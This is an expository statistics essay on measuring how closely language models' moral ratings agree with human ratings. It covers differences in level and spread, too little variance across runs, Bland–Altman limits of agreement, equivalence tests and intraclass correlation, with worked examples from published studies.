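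Category shifts like these partly cancel when averaged over the whole set, so a model can appear to have the right level. Unlike a uniform shift, they lower the correlation, but not by much. If the human item means have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the category shifts have one of 0.3, and the two are unrelated, then r is 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.94. A reader who saw only r might mistake the shortfall for random error.

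For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis calculated each rating by multiplying the three most likely answers by their probabilities and adding the results. The published formula doesn't rescale those probabilities to add up to 1, so any probability on other answers slightly lowers the rating. The human averages come from a single Qualtrics survey sample that Kirgis describes as nationally representative. Kirgis also found that the ratings of larger and more capable models were further from people's, although this result is based on a plot that compresses the ratings into two dimensions. The newest models in the set date from the first half of 2025.

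More recent models match people on some questions and differ widely from them on others. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The models read about two patients who need the same donated kidney, one of whom has a harmful habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. The table compares published human averages with the models' average over all configurations.

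| Question about the patient with the habit | Scale | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behavior? | 1–5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Responsible for the disease? | 1–5 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Responsible for being denied the kidney? | 1–5 | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Unfair to decide on the basis of the habit | 1–7 | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Responsible for the behavior | 1–7 | 5.95 | 5.38 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 1–7 | 5.17 | 3.89 |
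| At fault for not getting the kidney | 1–7 | 4.84 | 2.90 |

On the five-point questions, the average model and human ratings are nearly the same. On the seven-point questions, which belong to a second set of vignettes, the models average 1.7 points higher than people on unfairness and 1.9 points lower on fault.

The 0.57-point gap on responsibility for the behavior is an average over quite different cases. The second set of vignettes varied whether the patient could have known about the health risk. People's average rating stayed within 0.03 points across these conditions. The models' average was 6.38 when the patient knew and 3.87 when the patient neither knew nor had easy access to the information. The models held the informed patient slightly more responsible than people did, and the uninformed patient about two points less.

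Older models' average ratings were sometimes further from human averages. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In one, participants judged on a seven-point scale whether someone had validly consented to a medical procedure, to sex or to police entering a home. The average was 5.70 for people, 6.18 for GPT-4 and 2.22 for Llama 2. Like people, Llama 2 rated consent to sex highest and consent to police entry lowest, but all three of its averages were more than three points below the human ones.

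### Differences between items that are too large

Almeida and colleagues also repeated an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In both versions, a company chairman starts a program purely for profit. He knows that it will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 assigned more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. On a single scale from bad to good, these models' ratings of the two versions would therefore be further apart than people's. Claude 2.1 showed a smaller difference between the versions than people did.

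Another of the experiments measured hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly once it has turned out badly. The largest effect among people was 0.83, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings). Excluding Gemini Pro, which gave few usable answers, the models' effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, even though their average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.71.

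A large d can come from a big difference between averages or from a small standard deviation. The models' standard deviation averaged 0.88 points, compared with 1.62 for people, and this difference alone would raise a d of 0.83 to about 1.5. For the d values at the top of the models' range, either the averages must also have been further apart or the answers must have hardly varied.

Some of the excess spread across items arises because researchers compare one model with an average of many people. A human item mean can reach −4 only if every rater answers −4, so the means are less extreme than many of the individual ratings behind them. A model that resembled one person with firm views would therefore look exaggerated. In the thirty-action data, the human item means have a standard deviation of 2.89, but one person's ratings would typically have a standard deviation of up to about √(2.89²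 + 1.6²) = 3.3, which is nearly half the way from 2.89 to GPT-4o-mini's 3.77.

Models can also distinguish too little between items. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate a "Person X" who says that a man who has performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who has. On seven-point scales for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for "fair" and "just" in all 840 of its sessions. When the remark was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, people rated the speaker less harshly, and for construction workers their ratings were not reliably negative. Both models still rated the speaker well below the midpoint every time, and their ratings differed less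 between the cases than people's did.

### Answers that vary too little

The third fault is too little spread across respondents. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave text-davinci-003 each of 14 psychology surveys about 1,000 times. They couldn't do their planned analysis for six of the surveys because nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question. The subjects of these questions included politics and moral philosophy. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model responded as though the question had a correct answer.

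Answers that barely vary between runs can still depend on the order of the answer options. In a test by Park and colleagues, the model's self-reported politics were conservative in 99.6% of runs, but liberal in 99.3% after the order of the options was reversed.

Almeida and colleagues found the same lack of variation in newer models from several companies. The table gives the standard deviation of the answers for each condition or item, averaged within each task.

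| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a harmful side effect | 1.32 | 0.30 (average of four) |
| Praise for a helpful side effect | 1.41 | 0.77 (average of four) |
| Whether a deception is forbidden, permissible or obligatory | 0.53 | 0.16 (GPT-4), 0.30 (Gemini Pro) |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 1.23 | 0.74 to 0.92 (three models), 1.59 (Gemini Pro) |
| Judgments of a decision after its outcome | 1.62 | 0.88 (average of four) |

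On the deception task, GPT-4's average answers correlated 0.96 with people's, while its individual answers varied less than a third as much as theirs. But Gemini Pro's answers to the questionnaire varied more than people's, and so did GPT-4's in the consent experiment.

A model's variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature above the default to see a wider range of answers. Hosseini and colleagues used a temperature of 1, but the median model still gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of the sessions for a given condition, depending on the question.

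Variation across respondents and spread across items are easily confused because one limits the other. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share answering yes, so it is zero only if p is 0 or 1. In Knobe's original experiment, 82% of people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 23% said that he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered yes every time to the first question and no every time to the second. This removed all disagreement and widened the gap between the two questions from 59 percentage points to 100. An average near the end of a rating scale also limits the standard deviation. On a scale from −4 to 4, ratings that average −3.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.25.

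A model's ratings can be uniform without being extreme. In every run, Claude 2.1 gave the helpful chairman a 3 out of 6 for praise, which is in the middle of the scale.

### The argument that only order is meaningful

Someone could accept all of these numbers and still argue, in four steps, that the models don't disagree with people about right and wrong.

1. A rating scale has no fixed unit. The step from −1 to −2 need not represent the same amount of wrongness as the step from −3 to −4.
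2. People and models may therefore express the same judgment with different numbers.
3. A difference in level or spread may then reflect how they use the numbers rather than what they judge.
4. The order of the actions is the same however a rater uses the numbers, so only the order is meaningful.

The first step is hard to dispute. It rests on a distinction the psychologist S. S. Stevens made in 1946 between ordinal scales, which give only an order, and interval scales, whose steps are equal. The second step is also plausible, because some people readily use the ends of a scale and others avoid them.

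But the conclusion also rules out the Pearson correlation, r. A rating can be written as f(j), where j is the underlying judgment and f is the rater's way of turning judgments into numbers. If all we know about f is that it increases with j, then r isn't meaningful, because it depends on the shape of f. Anyone who dismisses differences in level on these grounds should therefore report a rank correlation, which is 0.78 in the thirty-action data, where r is 0.99.

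If only the order of the ratings had meaning, averages would have to be abandoned too. Suppose half the raters give one action a 0 and half give it a 4 on a five-point scale of wrongness, while ratings of another action are split evenly between 1 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so the first action seems worse. Changing the scale values from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 0, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 keeps their order, but the averages become 2 and 2.75, and the second action seems worse. Using item means therefore already assumes that the steps of the scale are at least roughly comparable.

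A milder version of the argument treats f as linear, with an unknown intercept and slope. Correlations and averages are then still meaningful, but level and spread are not. Defenders of the high correlations need this version, and some evidence bears on it.

The scale's labels are one reason to doubt that these differences merely reflect how raters use numbers. Llama 2's average of 2.22 for consent is on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, while the human average of 5.70 is on the agreeing side. Number use could explain this only if the model took "disagree" to mean agreement. On Kirgis's scale, most models gave breaches of mere social norms an average of about 0, which the label defines as not wrong at all. Labels are less helpful for interpreting differences near the ends of a scale, because "extremely wrong" may start at cheating for one rater and at murder for another.

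Example ratings in the prompt give a model more information about how people use the scale. In *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, a study of emotion rather than morality, GPT-4 rated how pleasant images were on a scale up to 100. Its average rating was 41.7 without examples and 45.6 with them, compared with 44.5 for people. The correlation with people's ratings hardly changed, from 0.87 to 0.86. But the examples raised ratings almost everywhere, including where they were already too high. The average for pleasant images rose from 75.8 to 83.0, closer to people's 89.6, while the average for images of "human concerns" rose from 35.4 to 40.1, further from people's 28.0.

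Researchers can change how a model uses a rating scale by showing it a few rated examples. This makes it harder to dismiss the differences that remain as just a different use of the scale. Schröder and colleagues also gave their models rated examples, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings were still 30% more spread out than people's. But a difference in level depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a different prompt might shrink it.

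Survey researchers routinely compare group averages on scales like these. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Aliah Zewail and colleagues that used moral ratings on a five-point scale from 90,802 people in 48 countries. If a gap between people and a model only reflects how they use the numbers, the same could be true of a gap between Nigeria and the Netherlands. Accepting this objection would therefore mean doubting comparisons between countries too, but that doesn't show the objection is false. Random assignment in an experiment balances habits of using the scale across groups, but nothing balances them between countries or between people and a model.

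Comparing two human samples gives some idea of how loosely people use the rating scale. On the elevator and debt items, two human samples differ by 0.28 and 0.71 points, and GPT-4o-mini's rating is more than a point beyond the more extreme sample on both items. Park and colleagues list effect sizes from the original experiments, a large replication project and text-davinci-003. For judgments of how generous a gift is, the two human effects are d = 0.69 and 0.78, while the model's is 9.25, partly because its answers varied so little. Other comparisons are less clear. In a scenario about a traffic ticket, the human effects were 0.80 and 0.95 and the model's was 1.27. In a trolley dilemma, the two human effects were 2.50 and 1.35, so they differed considerably from each other. The human baseline therefore has to come from the same items, and even then any two human samples may share habits that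 a model lacks.

Asking for a choice avoids the problem because it involves no rating scale. When Hosseini and colleagues asked who should receive the kidney, 67.6% of human participants chose the patient without the harmful habit. Models with reasoning enabled chose that patient 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. Most of the models' other answers were to decide at random. This fits their high ratings for unfairness, so at least here the ratings reflected a real disagreement.

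The ratings also suggest that models and people differ in more than how they use the scale. Of the four seven-point questions, unfairness has the lowest human average and the highest model average, and stretching or shifting a scale cannot reverse the order of the averages. It also cannot explain why the models' ratings of responsibility fell by 2.5 points between two conditions that people rated almost identically.

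Choices don't always match ratings. Vitali and Banaji told both models that they had money to share with Person X. Claude gave nothing to the speaker who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who thought the man and woman equally likely. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, though it had rated the first speaker poorly. Choices also depend on the scenario. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) reports on another study led by Penn State researchers in which models showed little of the indecision that people express. Hosseini and colleagues also contrast their result with earlier work in which models rarely chose a coin flip. They explain their result by noting that their two patients were identical except for the habit.

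The objection is therefore strongest when a model's ratings are uniformly stretched, so that every action falls on the same side of the midpoint as in people's ratings but further from it. Such a model may only be using the scale more freely. The objection is weakest when a model places actions on the other side of a labelled midpoint, reverses people's ordering or makes different choices. The results by moral category are harder to classify, because a stretch alone could raise the ratings for care and lower those for loyalty if people already consider the care violations worse.

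### When order is enough

Even a difference that comes purely from number use can cause errors, depending on what a researcher does with the ratings.

To choose material for an experiment, researchers only need a model's ratings to put the actions in the right order. A psychologist who needs ten mild wrongs and ten serious ones can have a model rank a few hundred candidates and take ten from each end, even if every rating is a point too low. The ranking must be accurate over the range in question, though, and ratings that clump together make it hard to find a finely graded series. They also make it risky to pick pairs that people consider equally bad, because people may rate two actions very differently even when the model gives them the same rating.

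Level and spread matter when ratings are compared with a cutoff. Suppose a company uses a model to flag any action rated below −3. In the thirty-action data, people's average ratings would flag four actions, while GPT-4o-mini's would flag all 14 bad ones, despite the correlation of 0.99. To someone whose post is removed as a result, it doesn't matter whether the model really judges the other ten actions more harshly than people do. The company could choose a different cutoff for the model, but it would need human ratings to set it.

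A model that replaces participants must reproduce the variation in their ratings as well as the averages. Researchers choose a sample size based on the effect they expect. By the usual calculation, they need about 24 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.83, the largest human effect in the hindsight experiment. If a pilot study with a model gave d = 1.43, the low end of the models' range, they would recruit only about nine people per group and have less than a 40% chance of detecting the human effect.

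Differences in level matter most when models are used to estimate public opinion, because the level is what is being estimated. Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of the 48 countries would answer. Dolan reports that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in other countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models were predicting people's ratings on the scale those people had used, so the errors can't be excused by saying that models use the scale differently.

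Opinion researchers often want to know what share of people hold a view, which depends on the spread of responses as well as the average. If ratings of an action follow a bell curve with a mean of −1, about 31% of people rate it above zero when the standard deviation is 2, but only about 2% do when it is 0.5. A model that gets the average right but varies too little between runs would therefore make a divided public look almost unanimous.

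Models may capture the spread of human ratings better when asked about it directly. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that prompting models for the standard deviation of human answers, or the proportion of people giving each answer, recovers the range of human responses better than common strategies do. Models predicted human variability fairly well this way, but their estimates of their own error were poorly calibrated, so researchers can't rely on those estimates to judge how far a model's averages are from people's.

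## Bland–Altman analysis of moral ratings

Hospitals face a similar problem when they consider replacing an established instrument with a cheaper or gentler one. Doctors need to know how much the two instruments' readings are likely to differ, but in the 1980s medical researchers almost always reported a correlation instead. The British medical statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman argued that this was a mistake and proposed analyzing the differences between the readings. Their method can be applied to moral ratings, with actions in place of patients, a model's ratings in place of the new instrument's readings, and people's average ratings in place of the established instrument's readings.

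### Two peak flow meters

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) used a small experiment to illustrate the mistake of treating correlation as agreement. Bland had 17 colleagues and relatives blow into two meters, one large and one mini, that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94. Most lay between 350 and 660 litres per minute, yet for any one person the meters could differ by nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction. Bland and Altman considered that difference unacceptable for clinical purposes.

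Bland and Altman objected that r does not change with the unit of measurement, so skinfold caliper readings correlate perfectly with the same readings halved. They also objected that r depends on the range of the readings. The correlation between the meters was 0.94 for everyone, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among those above 500. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree worse both below and above 500 than they do overall.

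Bland and Altman also thought it pointless to test whether the correlation differs from zero, because two instruments built to measure the same thing are bound to be related. Moral ratings from people and from a model trained on what people write are bound to be related too.

Bland and Altman's most useful example for judging a correlation of 0.99 is an earlier comparison of the same two kinds of meter. The researchers first found r = 0.992, then connected the meters so that both measured the same breath. This raised r to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". If a correlation of 0.992 can be materially improved, GPT-4o-mini's 0.991 in the thirty-action data can hardly mean that its ratings are practically the same as people's.

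Bland and Altman thought researchers used correlation to measure agreement because they copied one another. In their account, researchers first drew a scatter plot, then found a similar plot beside the correlation coefficient in a textbook and used the coefficient. Others followed their example, and journal referees sometimes complained when a paper left the correlation out.

### Plotting differences against averages

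The analysis starts with two numbers for each action. One is the difference, the model's rating minus the human mean, which is positive if the model rated the action more favorably. The other is the average of the two ratings. Here they are for six of the thirty actions:

| Action | People | Model | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a baby until it nearly died | −3.49 | −4.00 | −0.51 | −3.75 |
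| Breaking a captive's hand for information | −2.30 | −3.94 | −1.64 | −3.12 |
| Whipping a pony | −1.96 | −3.58 | −1.62 | −2.77 |
| Giving away a coat in the cold | 3.09 | 3.04 | −0.05 | 3.07 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten | 3.05 | 3.78 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Refusing a job with an arms maker | 2.40 | 3.86 | 1.46 | 3.13 |

A Bland–Altman plot has one point per action, with the difference between the model's and the human rating on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. If a model agreed perfectly with people, every point would lie on the horizontal line at zero. Chatfield, Cole and colleagues (2024) point out in *blandaltman* that this is the ordinary scatter plot rotated clockwise by 45 degrees and rescaled. The rotation is useful because the points in an ordinary scatter plot of two closely related measurements cluster along a diagonal, where differences of one rating point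 or more are hard to see.

Two numbers then summarize the plot. The mean difference, d̄, is the level difference between the model and people. The standard deviation of the differences, s, measures how much the gap varies from action to action. The limits of agreement are

d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. For the thirty actions, d̄ is −0.15 and s is 1.01, so the limits are −2.1 and 1.8. GPT-4o-mini might therefore rate an action about two points higher or lower than people do, on a scale eight points long, despite the correlation of 0.99.

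Another set of actions would give somewhat different limits, so Bland and Altman recommended confidence intervals for them. The standard error of the mean difference is s/√n, where n is the number of actions, and the standard error of each limit is about √(3s²/n). With 30 actions, a 95% interval extends 2.045 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
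|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.15 | −0.53 to 0.23 |
| Lower limit of agreement | −2.1 | −2.8 to −1.5 |
| Upper limit of agreement | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

Even at their narrowest, the limits are more than a point from zero on both sides. *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018) criticizes intervals that extend equally far on both sides of the estimate and describes exact ones, which extend further outward than inward. For the thirty actions, the exact intervals run from about −2.9 to −1.6 for the lower limit and from 1.3 to 2.6 for the upper limit, about a tenth of a point further out than the approximate ones. This shift would matter more in a smaller study.

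The width of these intervals depends on the number of actions, so recruiting more raters would do little to narrow them. Cesana and Antonelli (2024) report in *Sample Size for Agreement Studies on Quantitative Variables* that Bland usually recommends a sample of 100, which is enough to estimate each limit to within about 0.34 standard deviations. The figure is 0.65 with thirty actions and would be about 0.16 with all 464 scenarios from the 2023 study.

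The intervals are also calculated as if the actions were a random sample from a larger pool. They reflect sampling error, but not any bias from using published scenarios, which include few everyday or debatable acts.

### Opposite errors cancel in the mean

The mean difference of −0.15 is close to zero, and its confidence interval includes zero. On average, GPT-4o-mini rated bad actions 1.11 points lower than people did and good actions 0.69 points higher, so the gaps nearly cancel. The mean doesn't describe any of the actions well, since none has a difference between −0.51 and −0.05. A researcher who reported only the mean would miss these gaps and conclude that GPT-4o-mini is neither harsher nor more lenient than people.

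With the same errors, the mean difference would be −0.51 for 20 bad actions and 10 good ones, and 0.09 for 10 bad actions and 20 good ones.

The plot shows the cancellation as a clump of bad actions at the lower left and a clump of good ones at the upper right. In a straight-line fit to all thirty points, the difference rises by about 0.27 points for each one-point increase in the average rating. The correlation between differences and averages is 0.90, which leaves little doubt that the two are related.

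Horizontal limits are misleading when the differences slope like this, because they are too wide at every point along the scale and centered in the wrong place. In 1999 Bland and Altman added a remedy, which Chatfield and colleagues build into their software: fit a line to the differences and draw the limits around that line. For the thirty actions, this gives

difference = −0.21 + 0.27 × average, plus or minus 0.89

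The limits are then −2.0 and −0.2 for an action with an average rating of −3.3, and −0.2 and 1.6 for one with an average of 3.3. They are less than half as far apart as the horizontal limits, so the model's error is fairly predictable once we know which side of the scale the action is on. This makes the error easier to correct, which is what a calibration line is for.

Taking logarithms doesn't help here because some of the ratings are negative, and adding a constant to make them all positive would produce ratios that depend on the constant. Logarithms are the usual remedy in medicine because many instruments have errors that grow in proportion to the reading.

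### Choosing a tolerance before looking

Researchers can judge limits of −2.1 and 1.8 only after deciding how large a difference is acceptable. For the peak flow meters, Bland and Altman thought that a difference of 10 litres per minute would not change any treatment, while one of 100 would probably rule out the mini meter. They wanted researchers to set this tolerance in advance, both to help them choose a sample size and to keep them from adjusting the tolerance to fit their results.

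Moral ratings don't guide medical treatment, but they sometimes have a practical use that can determine how large an error is acceptable. For example, if a company uses ratings to decide which posts to remove, an error of half a point is harmless when few posts rate near the cutoff, but even a quarter of a point matters when many do.

Where there is no such use, the gap between two human samples is a reasonable standard. The researcher has two groups of people rate the same actions on the same scale, takes the difference for each action, and calculates the limits of agreement between the groups. If the limits between a model and the first group are no wider, the model is about as close to that group as a second group of people would be.

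The tolerance depends on how the groups are formed. Splitting one sample at random gives the strictest tolerance, because the halves differ only by chance. With 187 raters in each half and a typical standard deviation of 1.6 points, the limits would be about ±0.3. Separately recruited samples also differ in who signed up, when, and under what instructions. Ratings of the elevator and debt items differed by 0.28 and 0.71 points between two studies, which suggests a tolerance somewhat above ±0.3, though two items are far too few to set one. A researcher who wants to claim that a model can replace repeating a study should use separate samples, since repeating the study would mean recruiting a new sample.

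Psychologists often lack any such standard. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which compared two waves of ratings from 43 countries, found no substantive grounds for choosing a tolerance and used a standardized difference of d = 0.10. For ratings with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, that is 0.16 points. Two random halves of the thirty-action sample would not reliably agree that closely on a single action.

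A standardized tolerance can also be too wide for a model with erratic errors. For paired data, researchers may set the tolerance as a multiple of the standard deviation of the differences, which is larger when the errors are more erratic. A tolerance in rating points avoids this problem.

### Equivalence tests

A tolerance also lets researchers test for agreement. An ordinary significance test can't do this, since a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect". Almost all of the articles that concluded there was no effect did so from a non-significant result.

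Lakens recommends two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of Δ, one test asks whether the data rule out a true mean difference of −Δ or lower, and the other whether they rule out Δ or higher. For differences between paired ratings, the two statistics are

t_L = (d̄ + Δ) / (s/√n) and t_U = (d̄ − Δ) / (s/√n)

The model passes if t_L is above the critical value and t_U is below the negative of that value. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

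Lakens gives the example of a study which reported that people judged wrongs more harshly after exposure to organic food. In a replication with 184 people, the two groups averaged 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The tolerance was set at 0.384 points, based on the effect that the original study would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting, and both equivalence tests were significant. The replication could therefore rule out any effect larger than 0.384 points, which is a stronger conclusion than finding no significant difference.

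With a tolerance of half a point, the equivalence test on the thirty actions gives a t_L of 1.91 and a t_U of −3.53, and the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −0.46 to 0.16. Both t statistics exceed the critical value of 1.70 in magnitude, so GPT-4o-mini passes. It passes even though its rating is more than half a point from the human mean on 24 of the 30 actions, because the test assesses only the mean difference, in which positive and negative errors cancel.

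One remedy is to test the good and bad actions separately. The 90% intervals are −1.30 to −0.93 for the bad actions and 0.49 to 0.89 for the good ones, so the model fails both tests. Researchers should also choose this split in advance and base it on people's ratings or the design of the items.

Another remedy is to compare the limits of agreement with the tolerance. Cesana and Antonelli describe the same change in drug testing, where statisticians went from asking whether two products are equivalent on average to whether they are equivalent for each individual. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*, require the confidence intervals of the limits to fall within the tolerance. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini would pass only with a tolerance of at least about 2.8 points, over a third of the length of the scale.

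This test is strict, and the limits of agreement tend to be stricter than other methods in medicine too. Brousseau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 publications that analyzed repeated clinical measurements by the limits of agreement and by other methods. The methods led to different conclusions in ten of them, and in nine of those ten the limits indicated disagreement while an alternative indicated agreement. The thirty actions would also fail a more lenient version of the test. Caldwell's *Agreement Tests* (2024), a guide to a statistics package, describes one that counts how many differences fall within the tolerance and assumes nothing about their distribution. With a tolerance of one point either way, 18 of the 30 actions (60%) qualify, below the usual target of 95%.

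### The ends of the scale

A medical instrument can usually read higher or lower than another by any plausible amount. On a scale from −4 to 4, the largest possible difference depends on where the action sits. If both ratings have to stay on the scale, then

|difference| ≤ 2 × (4 − |average|)

The two ratings of an action can differ by as much as 8 points if their average is 0, but by no more than 1 point if their average is −3.5. All possible data points therefore lie inside a diamond, with the largest possible difference shrinking to zero at both ends of the scale.

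This makes small differences near the ends of the scale hard to interpret. The difference of −0.51 for shaking the baby is the smallest among the bad actions, but it is also the largest the scale allowed in that direction. The horizontal limits do not account for the ends of the scale. For an action that people rate 3, an upper limit of 1.8 implies that the model's rating could be 4.8, which is outside the scale.

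Each difference is easier to interpret as a share of the distance between the human rating and the end of the scale. For the bad actions, people's ratings were on average 1.25 points above the bottom of the scale, and GPT-4o-mini covered 89% of that distance. For the good actions, people's ratings were on average 1.01 points below the top, and the model covered 69% of that distance. The model's larger errors on bad actions thus come partly from the greater distance and partly from covering a larger share of it. Adding actions that people rate between −2 and 2 would be more informative, because the model would have room to err in both directions.

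### Two clumps of actions

The limits of agreement assume that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, with the same average and spread all along the scale. Cesana and Antonelli note that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and the differences for the thirty actions violate them badly, forming one group around −1.1 and another around 0.7. This makes the horizontal limits too wide. One or two of the 30 differences should fall outside them, but none does, and the most extreme are −1.64 and 1.46. Bland and Altman considered this the safer error, since limits that are too wide won't lead anyone to accept a poor instrument.

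Separate limits of agreement for each clump describe the data better. They are −1.9 to −0.4 for the bad actions and −0.2 to 1.6 for the good ones.

The slope is −0.09 among the good actions alone and −1.15 among the bad ones alone, so the overall slope of 0.27 comes from the jump between the clumps. If GPT-4o-mini just multiplied people's ratings by 1.3, the slope would be positive within each clump too. The model is further below people on the milder wrongs, such as whipping the pony, than on the worst ones, because it rates nearly all bad actions close to −4. (A model that gave every bad action exactly −4 would have a slope of −2 among them.) GPT-4o-mini therefore puts good and bad actions too far apart and different wrongs too close together.

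### Noise in the means

Bland and Altman warned that even a perfect new instrument won't agree with an old one whose readings are noisy. Human item means are noisy when few people rate each action. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points, a model whose ratings matched the true means exactly would still have limits of agreement of about ±1.0 with ten raters, narrowing to ±0.2 with 187. In the thirty-action data, noise in the human means accounts for only slightly more than 1% of the variance of the differences.

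The model's means can be noisy too. GPT-4o-mini's ten answers usually varied by a few tenths of a point or less, but its answers for giving away a coat in the cold had a standard deviation of 2.47. That spread and the mean of 3.04 are consistent with nine answers near 3.8 and one near −4. The coat is the only good action that the model seemed to rate lower than people did, apparently because of that one outlying answer. Without it, the difference would be about 0.7, in line with the other good actions. Schröder and colleagues published the standard deviations beside the means, which lets readers spot such outliers.

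Limits of agreement calculated from mean ratings describe how far the model is from people's average rating. Limits for one randomly chosen person must also include the variance between people, much as Bland and Altman added back measurement error after averaging repeated readings. For the thirty actions, this widens the limits to roughly −3.9 and 3.6. The limits between two randomly chosen people are wider still, at about ±4.4. A model can thus be closer to a randomly chosen person than another person is, simply because its ratings stay near the average.

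### Slopes that come from unequal spreads

The slope in a Bland–Altman plot has a simple algebraic origin. With s_m and s_h for the spreads across items of the model and of people,

slope = 2(s_m² − s_h²) / (s_m² + s_h² + 2r·s_m·s_h)

The slope is positive when the model's ratings are more spread out than the human ratings, and negative when they are less spread out. The spreads may differ because the model exaggerates or flattens the differences between actions. But noise also increases spread, so a slope can appear just because one set of mean ratings is noisy.

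Suppose the true mean ratings of some good actions have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a model reproduces them perfectly. If ten people rate each action with a standard deviation of 1.4, sampling noise raises the variance of the human means from 0.09 to about 0.29. The slope is then about −0.7, and the perfect model appears to distinguish far too little between the actions. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the noise variance from the standard deviation of the individual ratings and subtracting it from the variance of the means. In the thirty-action data the correction is negligible.

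Plotting the differences against the human means instead of the averages would be more misleading, because the human mean would then be on both axes and any chance error in it would push the difference the opposite way. Bland and Altman (1995) demonstrated this in *Comparing methods of measurement* with blood pressure readings from the finger and the arm. The differences, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm readings and 0.44 with the finger readings, both statistically significant. Their correlation with the average of the two readings was 0.17.

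The contrast is starker for the 16 good actions. The differences have a slope of −1.09 against people's ratings, which suggests that the model overrates the least admirable acts most. The slope is 1.10 against the model's ratings, which suggests the reverse, and −0.09 against the averages of the two. People and the model order these actions so differently that the two steep slopes come almost entirely from the choice of axis.

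Not everyone agrees that differences should be plotted against the average of the two methods. MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot*, a page in a software manual, cites a 2008 article by Krouwer for the option of plotting them against one method if it is a reference or "gold standard". Human means from a large sample are nearly as precise as a gold standard, but precision alone doesn't make them one, because a large sample can still be biased. Over all thirty actions the choice makes little difference, since the slope is 0.29 against the human means and 0.27 against the averages.

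## Intraclass correlation and the concordance coefficient

Limits of agreement are in rating points, so researchers have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Many prefer a single number that has a maximum of 1, like a correlation, but also falls when two sets of ratings differ in level or spread. The usual choices are the intraclass correlation (ICC), long a standard check on whether human judges agree, and the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For the thirty-action data, both are about 0.96, even though the limits of agreement are almost four points apart.

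### Variance between items, between raters and left over

An ICC is computed from a table with one row per item and one column per rater. A rater can be a person, a model or the average of a group. In this invented example, Model D matches people on three actions out of four, and the last column shows Model D's ratings all lowered by one point.

| Action | People | Model D | Model D, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
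| Stealing a friend's savings | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| Ignoring a greeting | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Holding a door open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Giving a stranger a kidney | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Ratings in such a table vary for three reasons. Both raters put some actions above others, one rater may be harsher overall, and the two may disagree about particular actions. Analysis of variance gives each source a mean square. With n items and k raters,

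MS_items = k × Σ(item average − grand average)² / (n − 1)

MS_raters = n × Σ(rater average − grand average)² / (k − 1)

MS_residual = Σ(leftover)² / ((n − 1)(k − 1))

A residual is a rating minus its item average and its rater average, plus the grand average. For people and Model D, the mean squares are 9.83 for items, 0.5 for raters and 0.5 for residuals. Lowering all of Model D's ratings by one point raises the rater mean square to 4.5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

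Disagreement about particular actions also inflates the first two mean squares, so the next step subtracts it. The variance between items is (MS_items − MS_residual)/k, the variance between raters is (MS_raters − MS_residual)/n, and the residual variance is MS_residual itself. The two main forms of the ICC are then

consistency = items / (items + residual)

agreement = items / (items + raters + residual)

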